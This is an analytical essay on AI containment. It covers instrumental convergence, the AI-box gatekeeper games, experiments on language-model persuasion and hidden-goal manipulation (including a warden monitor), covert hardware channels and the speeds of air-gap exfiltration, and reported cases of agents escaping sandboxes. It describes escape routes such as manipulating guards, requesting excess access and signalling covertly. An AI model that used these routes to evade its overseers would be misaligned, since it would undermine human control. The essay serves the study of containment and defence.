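# Could an AI with network access escape containment by social engineering and earning money online?

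## What the argument claims and what counts as escape

AI containment means keeping an AI system's actions and communications within limits set by its operators. The usual tool is a sandbox, a closed computing environment where a program runs without access to the systems around it. A stricter one is an air gap, the absence of any network connection between a computer and the outside world. Writers on the risks of advanced AI have argued for decades that neither would hold a capable enough system. It might get out by social engineering, which means deceiving or pressuring people into granting access or taking some other action. It might also send signals through its own hardware. Once online, it might earn money, buy help and pay for its own computers. For most of that time there were few real cases to test the argument against. Agents are AI models connected to tools such as a browser or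 command line, which act over many steps without a person directing each one. In 2026, some of OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environments and into other organisations' systems.

### A chain of five steps

In its classical form the argument runs like this:

1. The AI has a goal that more freedom of action would serve.
2. It finds some way to affect the world outside its container.
3. It gains helpers or money.
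4. It turns these into computing power.
5. Nobody can switch it off any longer.

The best-known version of the argument is in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. Katja Grace's reading guide *Superintelligence 8* (2014) lists the abilities that Bostrom thought would matter most, including social manipulation for getting free of human control, hacking for stealing hardware and money, and economic productivity for earning more. In his scenario, the AI first improves itself until it has all of these abilities. It then feigns friendliness while it prepares, escapes if it needs to, and only afterwards acts in the open. Bostrom counts an ability as a "superpower" only if it substantially exceeds that of the rest of civilisation combined, so his AI already surpasses humanity in every one of these skills before it tries to escape. Critics object that this assumes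 the abilities in dispute. It would be the wrong starting point for the AI systems of 2026, because someone has to show each ability separately.

A plan with many steps can also fail even when each step is likely to succeed. If every step had an 80% chance of success given the steps before it (an invented figure), the whole plan would succeed about one time in three. But some steps have substitutes, since stolen computers would work as well as rented ones, and a system running as thousands of copies gets thousands of tries. Multiplying the probabilities of the steps can therefore underestimate the chance of escape as well as overestimate it.

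In *The AGI Containment Problem*, Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016) describe a humbler way the chain might begin. ("AGI" is artificial general intelligence, an AI with roughly human ability across most tasks.) They imagine a system whose only objective is a high score in a Super Mario game. Human players have found bugs that let them run their own code inside such games and set the score to the largest number that fits in the game's four-byte score field, 2³¹ − 1, or about 2.1 billion. Suppose the software around the game copies that score into a wider field before passing it to the AI. The system could then get a still higher score by breaking out of the game and into the computer that runs it. By then it has broken out twice, gaining an enormously higher score each time, and is running code on a server that may have an internet connection. It can get this far without any desire for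 freedom. The story assumes that the system can find a new flaw at every layer, and reasoning about its goals can't show that it has that skill.

### Why resources would serve almost any goal

The general idea behind the first step is instrumental convergence. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) argues that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, but that sufficiently intelligent agents with very different final goals would still share many intermediate ones, because the same means are useful for many ends. Money and computing power are two such means. More computers can help a system prove a theorem, win at chess or run a shop. Continued existence is also useful for most goals; in Stuart Russell's example, a machine told to fetch the coffee can't do so if it is dead. Steve Omohundro, who had earlier described such tendencies as "basic AI drives", added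 that a system could protect itself by placing copies in distant locations, and could hire outsiders to do what it couldn't do itself. A system would have reason to earn money because money buys both labour and hardware, and the system need not know in advance which of them its goal will require.

Gallow challenged the thesis in *Instrumental Divergence*, using decision theory, the formal study of rational choice, to ask what an agent would do if its desires were drawn at random. He found some biases, towards choices that leave less to chance and towards keeping one's present desires. But he concluded that we should not think such an agent more likely than not to choose what promotes its survival or adds to its resources. One reply is that the thesis concerns getting into a better position for later choices, so a model of a single isolated choice tells us little about it. That seems right,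 but it leaves open how often later choices will matter to an AI's goal. An agent with a ten-minute task and all the permissions it needs, for example, has little use for a bank account. Even where the thesis holds, it doesn't show that an AI would have the means to act on its motive.

### Three senses of escape

People use the word "escape" for at least three different events.

One is *leaving the sandbox*, in which the AI reaches systems its operators meant to close off. Suppose a company asks an agent to repair a program on a sealed test machine, and the agent uses a flaw in the sandbox to open files on a neighboring server. It has left the sandbox even if it only reads the files and then returns to the repair.

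Another is *outside action*, in which the AI affects outside people or systems in ways that nobody authorised, wherever it runs. An agent that has permission to send a small firm's email might write to a customer, pose as the firm's accountant and obtain a password. It would be using access its operators gave it for something they had not allowed, without breaking through any barrier.

The third is *independent operation*: the AI keeps running on resources that its developer cannot switch off. Picture a copy of a model on rented servers under a false name, with the bills paid from an account the developer has never heard of. This is the event that the fifth step of the chain describes, and it is much harder to bring about than either of the others, for a reason that news reports tend to blur. A trained model is a large file of numbers, its weights, which does nothing until suitable computers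 run it. When an agent breaks into a distant server, its commands arrive there, but the weights normally stay in the developer's data centre, and stopping the computation there stops the agent. To operate independently the AI needs weights running somewhere else. (A thief could arrange that with no effort on the AI's part, since whoever holds the weights can run the model.)

The distinction also affects whether people could stop the AI by switching it off. The science writer Brian Clegg, whose mostly favourable review of Bostrom's book Grace quotes in *Superintelligence 13* (2014), thought Bostrom had paid too little attention to the ways people could pull the plug, if necessary by shutting down the power station. Kevin Kelly, in a passage Grace quotes alongside it, expected that engineers would simply reprogram any AI whose decisions they disliked. Both remedies work against an AI that has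 left its sandbox if its weights are still in a known building, but they do little after the fourth step of the chain, when there are copies on machines nobody has located.

Much of the disagreement about escape comes from confusing these senses. Someone who says AI has already escaped may mean that agents got out of OpenAI's test environments, while someone who says no AI has ever escaped may mean that the developer could always shut the system down. They may agree on every fact. The confusion is more harmful within a single argument, when evidence that an agent can get out of a sandbox is treated as evidence that it could survive on its own outside. Surviving would require paying for servers month after month without attracting attention, which takes abilities that breaking out of a sandbox doesn't test.

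### An isolated system and a connected one

The classical argument concerned an AI that its makers had cut off from everything, and for such a system nearly all the difficulty lies in the second step. The system needs a channel to the outside, and the only candidates are the gatekeeper, meaning the person who can decide whether to let it out, and any physical traces its hardware gives off. An air gap, meaning the absence of a network connection, closes the most obvious route, but Babcock and colleagues thought it insufficient on its own. Developers who run into technical trouble may add unplanned connections, and an air gap doesn't stop a system from tampering with the records of its own tests. They also noted that researchers learn what an AI can do by testing it, so the tests that would show whether testing is safe may themselves be unsafe.

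Isolation also makes an AI less useful, because any useful answer it gives is a way of affecting the world. Scott Alexander's *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016) imagines a superintelligence in an airtight chamber deep in a cave, with only trained security experts to talk to, and calls it "possibly safe but definitely useless". If the experts ask for a cancer cure and get one, they must either ignore it or inject millions of people with a chemical that the AI chose.

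The operators of a connected system have already granted much of the second step. An agent that books travel or repairs software needs network access to do its job, so it doesn't have to talk a gatekeeper into anything. The remaining questions are how far its permissions extend, whether anyone would notice misuse, and whether institutions such as banks, cloud companies and employers would deal with a customer who cannot prove who they are. Alexander thought the money step looked easier once a system had network access. He cited Satoshi Nakamoto, the unknown inventor of Bitcoin, who turned a design posted on an internet forum into a multibillion-dollar fortune, as a lower bound on what a superintelligent programmer with internet access could do. This is weak evidence, because it is one spectacular success picked out after the fact from a great many forum posts, and a fortune on paper would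 still have to be turned into a working data centre.

So evidence about one kind of system carries over poorly to the other. We learn nothing about what an agent with a browser can do from a person's refusal to release an isolated AI, and little about air gaps when an agent misuses its browser.

### How the idea of boxing developed

An early fictional example of the connected case is Thomas J. Ryan's novel *The Adolescence of P-1* (1977), in which a program learns to break into computers, spreads through them, acquires an interest in its own survival and in resources, and fakes its own death to gain time. A well-known early argument about the isolated case came from the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge, who wrote in 1993 that confinement is inherently impractical. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do.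 He thought that over years of the prisoner's time, the prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to lead to freedom. The analogy depends on the difference in speed and assumes that the masters act on the advice.

In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky reported a role-playing test of whether an AI could persuade a gatekeeper to release it. The debate then turned to how little an AI could say and still be useful. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) examined the "Oracle AI", a system that only answers questions, and found considerable problems even with this narrow design. That same year, Roman Yampolskiy proposed a stricter limit, which would allow an untrusted AI only a small set of possible answers, such as yes and no. This makes persuasion far harder, but it also rules out most of the uses people would want the AI for.

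Bostrom's book gathered these ideas under the heading of capability control. The philosopher John Danaher, who summarised the chapter for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, separates its two kinds of box. Physical containment restricts the equipment through which an AI can act, and might include a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals. Informational containment restricts what passes in and out, down to a text terminal that prints only "yes" or "no". Bostrom thought physical containment simple, but suspected that it might have subtle weaknesses nobody had foreseen. He was sceptical of informational containment because the people who relay messages can be manipulated. A developer could combine the two, but he thought a perfectly isolated system close to impossible as long as anyone interacts with it. He also discussed tripwires, detectors that shut the project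 down at signs of an attempted breach or a sudden gain in ability, and warned that impatient developers might come to ignore them. Grace concluded that boxing mostly gains time, since a less careful group may build an uncontained AI in the meantime.

Babcock and colleagues treated containment more as an engineering problem. They proposed layers of protection, so that a flaw in one layer would not be fatal, with alarms in the outer layers to catch an AI that got past the inner ones. They also graded measures as light, medium or heavy by how much they burdened developers. They thought light measures were enough for research in 2016, and were the only ones anyone was likely to adopt.

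### What the 2021 proof shows

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) proved that no general method can check beforehand, without error, whether a given AI is safe to let act. Its definition of containment is stricter than the everyday one, because a control strategy must stop the machine from acting whenever there is reason to predict harm to humans and allow it to act otherwise. Such a strategy needs a procedure, *Harm(R, D)*, that always finishes and always determines correctly whether running any program *R* on any input *D* will harm people.

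The proof relies on the halting problem. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can decide, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. For any program *T* and input *I*, one can build a new program that runs *T* on *I* in isolation, where it can't hurt anyone, and then does something harmful. The new program harms people exactly when *T* stops on *I*, so a perfect harm checker could be used to decide whether *T* stops. Because this works for every *T* and *I*, the checker would solve the halting problem, and therefore cannot exist.

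To extend this result to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that such a machine can run any program on any input and can take at least one harmful action. These assumptions are mild, so the result covers far more than superintelligence. They acknowledge this, noting that nobody can formally guarantee that opening a phone app will not set off a nuclear war, yet people use their phones every day.

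The theorem rules out a single method that is right about all programs. Someone could still be right about a particular program, or about most of the programs that anyone will ever build. The paper offers a comparison with the "busy beaver", the program of a given size that writes the most symbols before it stops. No general method can identify busy beavers of every size, but an online collaboration settled the five-state case, still open in 2021, with a computer-checked proof in 2024.

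A checker may also make only one kind of mistake. If it blocks every program it cannot prove harmless, it never lets a harmful one through, and its only mistakes are blocking harmless programs. The theorem rules out a checker that makes no mistakes of either kind, so an operator who accepts lost usefulness, as in Alexander's cave, can have this kind of safety without contradicting the theorem.

Containing a program is also a different task from predicting whether it will cause harm. A sandbox blocks certain actions when the program attempts them, without working out what the program will eventually do. A program with no route to the network can't send anything over it, whether or not anyone can decide if the program halts. Alfonseca and colleagues argue that formal verification, the mathematical proof that software behaves as intended, works only for highly restricted programs such as those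 for train scheduling, and that a superintelligence meant to tackle epidemics or poverty could not be so restricted. That is a fair objection to verifying the AI, but it applies much less to verifying the sandbox, which is a separate and far simpler piece of software whose flaws engineers can look for one at a time.

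## Persuading the person who guards the system

An isolated AI that cannot break out of its hardware may still be able to talk to the person who guards it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argued in 2002 that a "transhuman" AI, one well above human ability, could escape even if its only link to the world were a text conversation with its makers. He thought it could make the guard want to let it out, so it would not need to breach the hardware. His boldest claim was that a transhuman mind could "take over a human mind through a text-only terminal".

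The usual reply was that a guard can always say no. People told Yudkowsky they couldn't imagine anything that would change their minds once they had decided. In a later essay, *Shut up and do the impossible!*, he answered that people who can't think of a convincing argument could still be convinced by one they haven't thought of. That is fair, but it doesn't show that such an argument exists.

### The rules of the AI-box experiment

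Yudkowsky proposed to settle the matter with a game. One person plays the AI, another plays the gatekeeper, and they talk by text in a private channel for at least two hours. If the gatekeeper hasn't released the AI by the end, the AI player pays a small sum. Yudkowsky played the AI against Nathan Russell in March 2002 for $10, and against David McFadzean that July for $20. In both games, the players agreed on only two rules, the minimum time and secrecy. Yudkowsky wrote the full protocol afterwards and reported that he had followed the AI player's part of it both times.

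The AI player may lie, plead and threaten within the story, but may not offer or threaten anything in the real world, so the player can't promise the gatekeeper $100 after the game. The gatekeeper must release the AI voluntarily. Tricking the gatekeeper into typing the words of release in answer to some other question doesn't count, and neither does getting the gatekeeper to accept a machine design that a real AI could obviously use to escape.

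The gatekeeper has to keep talking until the time is up, but is otherwise free to resist by any means, including bad logic, flat refusal and dropping out of character. A single gatekeeper has the power and the right to release the AI, and may not consult real friends during the game. Some of the rules favour the AI player. A gatekeeper who demands a cure for cancer must accept that the AI has supplied one, and the AI player decides the result of any test the gatekeeper runs. Unlike the gatekeeper in the game, a real guard could send the cure to a laboratory and might catch the AI in a lie.

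Neither player may reveal what they said unless both agree. Yudkowsky wanted to stop readers from reading the winning argument and deciding it would never have worked on them.

### Who got out

Yudkowsky won both of the 2002 games. People then offered him thousands of dollars if he could talk them into releasing him, and he played three more games after checking that they could afford to lose the money. By his own account in *Shut up and do the impossible!*, he won the first of these and lost the other two, which makes three releases in five games. He then stopped because he disliked who he became when he started to lose. His only hint about his method was that there was no clever trick and he had done it "the hard way".

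Five games are too few to show that higher stakes make a gatekeeper harder to persuade. Yudkowsky won both of the low-stakes games and only one of the three high-stakes ones, but if the stakes made no difference and his three wins fell at random among the five games, he would have won both low-stakes games 30% of the time. The gatekeepers also differed. Yudkowsky thought the later ones were mostly curious, and not sincerely convinced that no AI could sway them.

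Other people took up the game, with mixed results. A player called Tuxedage lost as the AI in January 2013, then beat a gatekeeper called SoundLogic later that year. *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)* describes that game; the other win in the title was as gatekeeper. Two more losses followed within weeks. The game against SoundLogic used altered rules that barred the gatekeeper from typing "k" after every message without reading it, or from browsing the web during the game. Tuxedage considered a win for the AI player a "statistical anomaly" and could point to hardly any besides Yudkowsky's. When asked later, SoundLogic decided that releasing the AI had not been the right decision, and described going through something like a phase of wanting to let it out.

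In a more recent game, the gatekeeper was Datawitch, a software engineer who had thought that losing was impossible. In *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, Datawitch describes giving in to a housemate called Ra after about four hours. The two typed to each other from separate rooms, with no money at stake.

### What the games can show

Yudkowsky set out to refute people who claimed that no words from anyone could get them to open the box. Although there have been few games, even one voluntary release shows that the gatekeeper who made this claim was wrong, and it suggests that others who feel equally certain could be wrong too.

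These games are nearly useless for estimating how often a guard would give way, and Yudkowsky called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". Three wins in five games is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 15% to about 95%. Even that range assumes a fair sample, but Yudkowsky chose his early opponents for their confidence. Players may also report surprising results more readily than dull ones. A commenter under Datawitch's post had won easily as gatekeeper without reporting it, and wondered how many others had done the same. Another commenter offered to play gatekeeper for $10,000 against an AI player's $1,000, and predicted that nobody would accept.

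Another problem is that Datawitch knew letting Ra out would hurt nobody. Several commenters suspected that gatekeepers give in because they don't take the game seriously, or because a victory for the AI would make people take AI risk more seriously. Outsiders can't rule this out when the conversations are secret. One person did read the log of SoundLogic's game and confirmed that the players had followed the rules, but this doesn't explain why SoundLogic gave in.

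Publishing more accounts of games would not settle the argument, as Yudkowsky foresaw. *How To Win The AI Box Experiment (Sometimes)* (pinkgothic, 2015) describes one game. A commenter on it recalled Yudkowsky's worry, then confirmed it by writing that, if worried the AI might be unfriendly, they would never do what that gatekeeper had done. The commenter may have been right about that game, but a different AI player, or the same one facing the commenter, might have tried something else.

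Real guards would have protections that the experiment's rules remove. They could end the conversation, delay a decision or ask a colleague, and their employer could require several people to agree before anyone let the AI out. Yudkowsky listed versions with a committee of gatekeepers as possible future tests. He also pointed out that lax security would help the AI, since it might then need to persuade only a night janitor with a phone.

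The games also handicap the AI player, and Datawitch argued that the results should be taken seriously for this reason. The AI player is an ordinary person who has only a few hours and cannot exploit a hidden flaw or offer a real bribe. A real guard might work eight-hour shifts for years against a system that never tires. If a housemate can win in four hours, a much better persuader should win more often. That seems right for a lone gatekeeper playing under these rules, but the argument applies less well to a guard who believes the danger is real and needs a colleague's consent to open the box.

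### Prisoners and guards

A commenter on Datawitch's post suggested that prisoners and prison staff play this game a million times a day, and that the prisoners almost always lose. Some prisoners are smarter than their guards, and they have a strong motive and years to work on them. If a text conversation could reliably get a person to give in, we might expect more prisoners to talk their way out.

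Another commenter, who worked in a hospital system, doubted that escapes were so rare. They remembered two alerts about prisoners who had escaped their escorts during medical treatment, and mentioned a Pennsylvania jail that lost two prisoners in one year. But these prisoners seem to have slipped past their guards without persuading them, so the examples weaken the claim that prisons hold everyone but not the point about persuasion.

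A better reply is that prisoners are human, so even the cleverest is only a little cleverer than the guards compared with the gap that Yudkowsky had in mind. The record of prisons is therefore evidence about contests between near equals. Prisons have also had centuries to learn from their failures, and they can tolerate a few escapes because the police usually catch the prisoner. An AI that had copied its weights to unknown machines might be impossible to recapture. All of this depends on the AI being so far ahead of its guards, and critics of the classical argument say that its supporters assume this without showing it.

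Prisons also don't rely on the willpower of one officer. The guard who talks to a prisoner every day usually has no authority to free anyone, because courts and parole boards make that decision under written procedures. The prison analogy is therefore a good argument for separating the person who talks to the AI from the people who can release it. It offers little support for letting a single guard do both, which is the arrangement Yudkowsky argued against.

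### How far language models move opinions

For most of the history of this debate, people could only role-play the AI. Researchers can now test how well a language model persuades people. They usually ask participants how much they agree with a statement, on a scale from 0 to 100, before and after a conversation. They then measure the effect by comparing the answers of people the model tried to persuade with those of a control group.

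*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these experiments, in which 19 models argued with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom about 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and shifted people's views by an average of 9.4 points. The researchers estimated that combining the best model, instructions and training would move people by 15.9 points, and those who initially disagreed by 26.5 points. A conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a short written message from the same model.

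These models seemed to persuade mostly by supplying a great deal of information. The conditions that produced more checkable claims also tended to produce larger shifts, while giving a model personal details about its partner added less than one point. This fits poorly with the idea of an AI that studies its guard to find the one weak spot, which is roughly how Tuxedage advised people to play. In the most persuasive conditions, nearly 30% of the claims were inaccurate.

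Those experiments left open whether a model could beat people who persuade for a living. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, found that it could, across 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The AI's opponents included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation. The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points, and the AI by 4.6 points more. None of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI's. The AI also beat professional fundraisers at getting people to donate part of a £1 bonus, even though the fundraisers' own firm had raised money for the charity. The AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, and the fundraisers by about 7 pence.

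For anyone designing a box, the most useful result is that the AI lost its lead over debaters who had trained against it when Hackenburg and colleagues held it to roughly human message length and pace. Without those limits, it wrote 294 words per message and answered almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. An operator could easily impose the same limits on a boxed system. The system would still be as persuasive as a coached debating champion, though, and the limits might do nothing against an AI that persuades in some other way.

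People in the same experiments were poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were wrong had almost no relation to whether the listener thought the persuader had made things up. This suggests that a guard could not rely on sensing when the AI is lying.

The AI's effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers went back to 2,782 of the participants five to ten months later. That is a serious weakness for a political campaign, but it may matter much less here, because an AI that wants to be let out needs its guard to agree only once. SoundLogic's change of heart, for example, came after the game was over.

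Most of this work concerns politics in one country. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on public policy, finance and health with 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. They define manipulation as influence that bypasses a person's ability to reason, such as by misrepresenting facts or exploiting biases, whereas rational persuasion offers reasons the person can examine. They compared conversations with the model to one-sided information cards. In public policy and finance, the model changed both beliefs and some behaviour more than the cards did. In health, it changed some beliefs but had no significant effect on what people were willing to do. Results from India usually differed from those in the other two countries.

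Akbulut and colleagues also counted manipulative tactics, such as appeals to guilt and fear, in the policy conversations. These appeared in 30.3% of the model's replies when it was told to use them, and in 8.8% when it had only a hidden goal. How often a model used these tactics did not consistently predict whether it succeeded, so a supervisor who scans the conversation for them could miss the messages that are persuading the guard.

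### From an opinion to a broken rule

Nobody had told the participants in these experiments to refuse, and they lost nothing by changing their minds. Felix Simon, an Oxford researcher who studies the effects of AI on society, argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026) that it may be hard to turn persuasive ability into influence outside the laboratory. A gatekeeper is particularly hard to influence, because the operator has chosen that person, warned them and given them a rule to follow.

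Points on a scale don't translate into a chance of release. Suppose, using invented figures, that a guard's willingness to open the box is 2 out of 100 and that the guard would open it at 50. A shift of 26.5 points, the largest in the 2025 estimates, would not be enough. But these estimates are averages, and a mean of ten points could come from everyone moving by ten or from one person in ten moving by a hundred. In the second case, some guards would open the box. Repeated attempts also raise the chance of release. If a guard would give way in one conversation in a thousand, and the conversations were independent, the chance of at least one release in a thousand conversations would be about 63%.

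Changing what people do also seems to work differently from changing what they think. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 14,779 people in which models urged participants to sign real petitions with their own names and email addresses. Signing rose by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and by 19.7 in the other. But the models and strategies that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Giving people information about the issue was among the best ways to change their minds but the worst of eight strategies for getting them to act, though it still worked. So a model's score on a test of changing opinions is a poor guide to how many guards it could get to act.

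The effects on action came mainly from people who already supported the cause. If the same is true of gatekeepers, the main worry is someone who already half thinks the AI deserves more freedom, and steadfast sceptics should be safer. That is uncertain, because signing a petition takes a minute and breaks no rule. The petition study includes a caution that more demanding actions may be different.

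*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 people, some of whom first read a short notice that developers or users can instruct a model to persuade, so its information may be biased or selective. The notice gave them some protection against persuasion. A gatekeeper would have far more warning, so they should be harder to persuade than the typical participant in an opinion study.

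Knowing that the other party is a machine may have the opposite effect. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people debated questions such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote all the replies, but some participants thought they were talking to a person and others to an AI. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less, apparently because they saw no point in trying to change its mind, and were persuaded more. In the box games the gatekeeper always knew that the opponent was human, so the games may have understated the risk in this respect.

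Tuxedage advised gatekeepers to argue less, because the more they defended their position, the more the AI would corner them. This is compatible with the finding that people do better when they push back, if refusing and arguing are different skills. Pushing back helps people who are still deciding, but a guard who has already decided doesn't need to win the debate or even take part in it.

*LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) is a small study, but it is the closest controlled test of the gatekeeper's situation. In it, 120 people made four decisions with an AI's advice, and in two of them the AI had a hidden goal. One decision was how much access to give a coding assistant helping to build a website. In the dishonest version, the assistant's goal was to be able to read and change everything in the user's home folder. Across the scenarios, users with no other adviser made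 the choice that served the AI's hidden goal 65.4% of the time.

That rate is far higher than the opinion studies would suggest, but it comes from online participants playing a part, not from guards. They had no warning that the assistant might be working against them, and no folder of their own was at risk. Some would probably have made the same choice without any pressure. The study gives a better picture than the box game of how a request for freedom might look in practice. An assistant with a plausible job asks for slightly more access than the job needs and doesn't mention escape.

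Wachowiak and colleagues then added a second model, a "warden", that read the conversation and privately warned the user of possible manipulation but could not block anything. The dishonest AI's success rate fell to 30.4%, even though the warden was a weaker model than the dishonest AI. The warden also made users somewhat too suspicious, and those with honest assistants made the right decision 8.6 percentage points less often. This did little harm in the file-access scenario, where users with a warden seldom refused an honest assistant and usually offered it narrower access, such as to the particular files it needed.

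## Signalling through hardware when there is no network

Even a guard who refuses every request controls only the channels that the operators know about. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom suggested that an isolated AI whose makers had given it no equipment for acting on the world might still generate radio waves "by shuffling the electrons in its circuitry in particular patterns" and so affect nearby radio receivers.

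Every working computer gives off some radio noise. Bostrom gives an example from 1975, when Steven Dompier wrote a program for the Altair 8800, an early home computer with no radio transmitter. When the program ran, a transistor radio held close to the machine played music. But Dompier knew what effect he wanted and could check the result by listening to a radio.

Bostrom wrote that an AI might do this "by thinking", which goes further than the example. A current language model does much the same arithmetic for every word it produces, so changing the topic has little effect on what its processors do. It would have far more influence over the hardware if its operators let it write and run programs, as they do with most agents. A boxed system that only answers questions is therefore less able to signal this way than a boxed agent.

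### The evolved radio

The experiment people usually cite here comes from Bird and Layzell's 2002 paper, *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, in which an evolutionary algorithm designed circuits. Such an algorithm generates random candidate designs, scores them, and breeds new candidates from the ones that score best. The candidates were physical circuits. A computer wired ten transistors together in different ways by setting electronic switches on a board, then measured what each circuit did.

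The task was to produce an oscillator, a circuit whose output rises and falls at a steady rate, here 25,000 times a second. Engineers normally set the rate with a capacitor, a component that stores charge, but Layzell wanted an oscillator without one. Transistors alone are very unlikely to oscillate by chance, and preliminary trials that rewarded only oscillation confirmed this. He therefore gave some credit for any strong output, even noise, to get the search started. For outputs above 60 cycles a second, the score was:

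score = *a* + *k* × (*f*min / *f*max) × (*f*target − |*f*target − *f*|)

*a* is the strength of the output, *k* is a constant, and *f* is the average frequency over 20 readings taken within two thousandths of a second. *f*min and *f*max are the lowest and highest readings, so the second part of the score is greatest when the output is steady and exactly on target.

Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators, within 1% of the target frequency. Some other circuits scored well but did not oscillate stably. Their output was weak and its frequency fluctuated rapidly, but it had to look steady for only two thousandths of a second to earn a good score. Bird and Layzell concluded that these circuits had apparently amplified radio signals from personal computers in the laboratory, using the metal tracks on the circuit board as an aerial.

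Popular accounts overstate the radio's success. Bostrom describes it as producing the desired oscillation, and How We Get To Next's *Animals vs Robots* says the circuit settled on a reliable wave much like that of an engineer-designed oscillator. In the original paper, the radio circuits failed at the task, and the scoring rule did not detect the failure.

Bostrom also writes that some circuits "sensed whether the motherboard was being monitored" with an oscilloscope, an instrument that displays electrical signals. The paper explains that in some earlier experiments, current flowed through the oscilloscope and made it part of the circuit, so the circuit stopped working when someone unplugged the oscilloscope. Other circuits stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. This explanation is more mundane than Bostrom's wording may suggest to readers worried about AI systems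 that behave differently under observation.

The experiment is still good evidence that a search process can exploit physical effects its designers ignored. Layzell was trying to build an oscillator, and the algorithm was given no information about radio waves. Studying the design on paper might not have revealed the effect either. When the researchers simulated one of the successful oscillators, including all the stray electrical effects they expected to find in it, the simulation did not oscillate. An engineer who checks an AI's container against its blueprint could miss a communication channel in the same way.

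The experiment is much weaker evidence that an AI could escape by sending signals. The circuits received radio signals but sent none, and the algorithm that produced them selected for higher scores without any planning. Bird's *Towards Epistemically* attributes the result to the relaxing of many normal engineering constraints. An AI on an ordinary server has no comparable freedom to rewire its processor. The algorithm also got a score after every attempt, so it could keep whatever worked. An isolated AI would usually have no way to learn whether anyone had received its signal, so it would have to get the transmission right without feedback.

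### What researchers have sent across air gaps

Since the 1990s, security researchers have repeatedly shown that software on an isolated computer can leak data to a receiver with no network connection between them. Park, Yoo and colleagues (2023) concluded in *A Survey on Air-Gap Attacks* that closed networks no longer keep data safe, though they also described research on such attacks as in its infancy. Their conclusion about closed networks seems too strong for most organisations, because nearly all of these demonstrations took place in laboratories. The Stuxnet worm, the best-known real attack on isolated computers, probably got in on a USB drive that somebody carried.

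In September 2026, Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, said on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast that he could not be confident an air gap would be enough to contain future models, and mentioned that two nearby computers could communicate through heat. Dellinger (2026), in *OpenAI Researcher Warns Air-Gapped Computers Can Talk Through Heat. Technically, He’s Right*, agreed that computers can do this but argued that people should deal with real threats first.

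The published speeds help explain both reactions. The Chinese news report 凤凰网's *靠机器热源“说话* (2026) traces Brown's example to a 2015 experiment at Ben-Gurion University in Israel, which sent about one to eight bits an hour between computers no more than 40 centimetres apart. (A bit is a 0 or 1, and a letter of ordinary text takes eight.) Other methods are far faster. *RAMBO* (2024) reports hundreds of bits a second to a nearby receiver, and the fastest demonstrations have reached a few thousand. Most published distances range from a few centimetres to tens of metres.

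In these experiments, the researchers had already put their own software on the isolated machine. Getting software there is a large part of the difficulty for a human spy, but an AI is already there because its operators installed it. That doesn't give the AI full control of the machine. Some methods require administrator privileges or access to particular components, and an operator can withhold both.

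The other condition is a receiver, and the AI has no advantage in meeting it. In the 2015 experiment, the researchers controlled both computers. *COVID-bit*, a later demonstration from Ben Gurion University, has a range of two metres or more and relies on someone close by with a phone or laptop. Its inventor describes this person as "a nearby insider or spy".

### Why the weights could not leave this way

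Even with a receiver in place, these channels are much too slow to carry an AI. If a model's weights fill one terabyte (8 trillion bits), sending them at 1,000 bits a second, without errors or interruptions, would take about 250 years. At eight bits an hour, it would take more than 100 million years. A file a hundred times smaller would still take two and a half years at 1,000 bits a second. Sending the full terabyte in a month would require about 3 million bits a second.

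Even the slowest channel, however, could leak a secret or carry a brief request if someone listened for long enough. A message of a hundred letters, which is longer than a typical password, comes to 800 bits. Sending it would take less than a second at 1,000 bits a second and about four days at eight bits an hour.

So the AI could not get its weights out through a channel like this. At most it could reach a helper, a person or another machine. The AI could then operate independently only if the helper got hold of the weights, over an ordinary network or on a disk. An AI cut off from the internet also can't recruit the helper online beforehand.

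### The need for an accomplice

The main objection to the radio story is that it assumes an accomplice but presents the AI as escaping alone. Standard computer security terminology supports this objection. The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, defines a covert channel as a link between "two cooperating entities". If one of them is a person with access to the room, radio signals seem an odd choice, because that person could carry out a one-terabyte drive in a pocket, while sending the same data by radio would take 250 years.

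The accomplice could also be another AI. In October 2026, OpenAI reported an experiment in which two AI agents exchanged information while running in separate virtual machines, which are simulated computers that software keeps apart. Pinheiro's *AI Covert Communication Channels* (2026) says the agents had no conventional network connection and no shared files that they could write to. They signalled through hardware that the two virtual machines shared. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's isolated red-team AI agents built a hidden CPU cache channel* identifies them as red-team agents, which look for weaknesses in a system by attacking it.

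This is the closest real case to Bostrom's suggestion, and it shows that current agents can use an obscure physical effect. As Pinheiro points out, security researchers already knew about the effect, so the agents did not discover it. Their task was also easier than that of an AI behind an air gap, because they ran on the same hardware and were cooperating with each other. No AI model is known to have signalled across an air gap to the outside, by radio or any other physical means.

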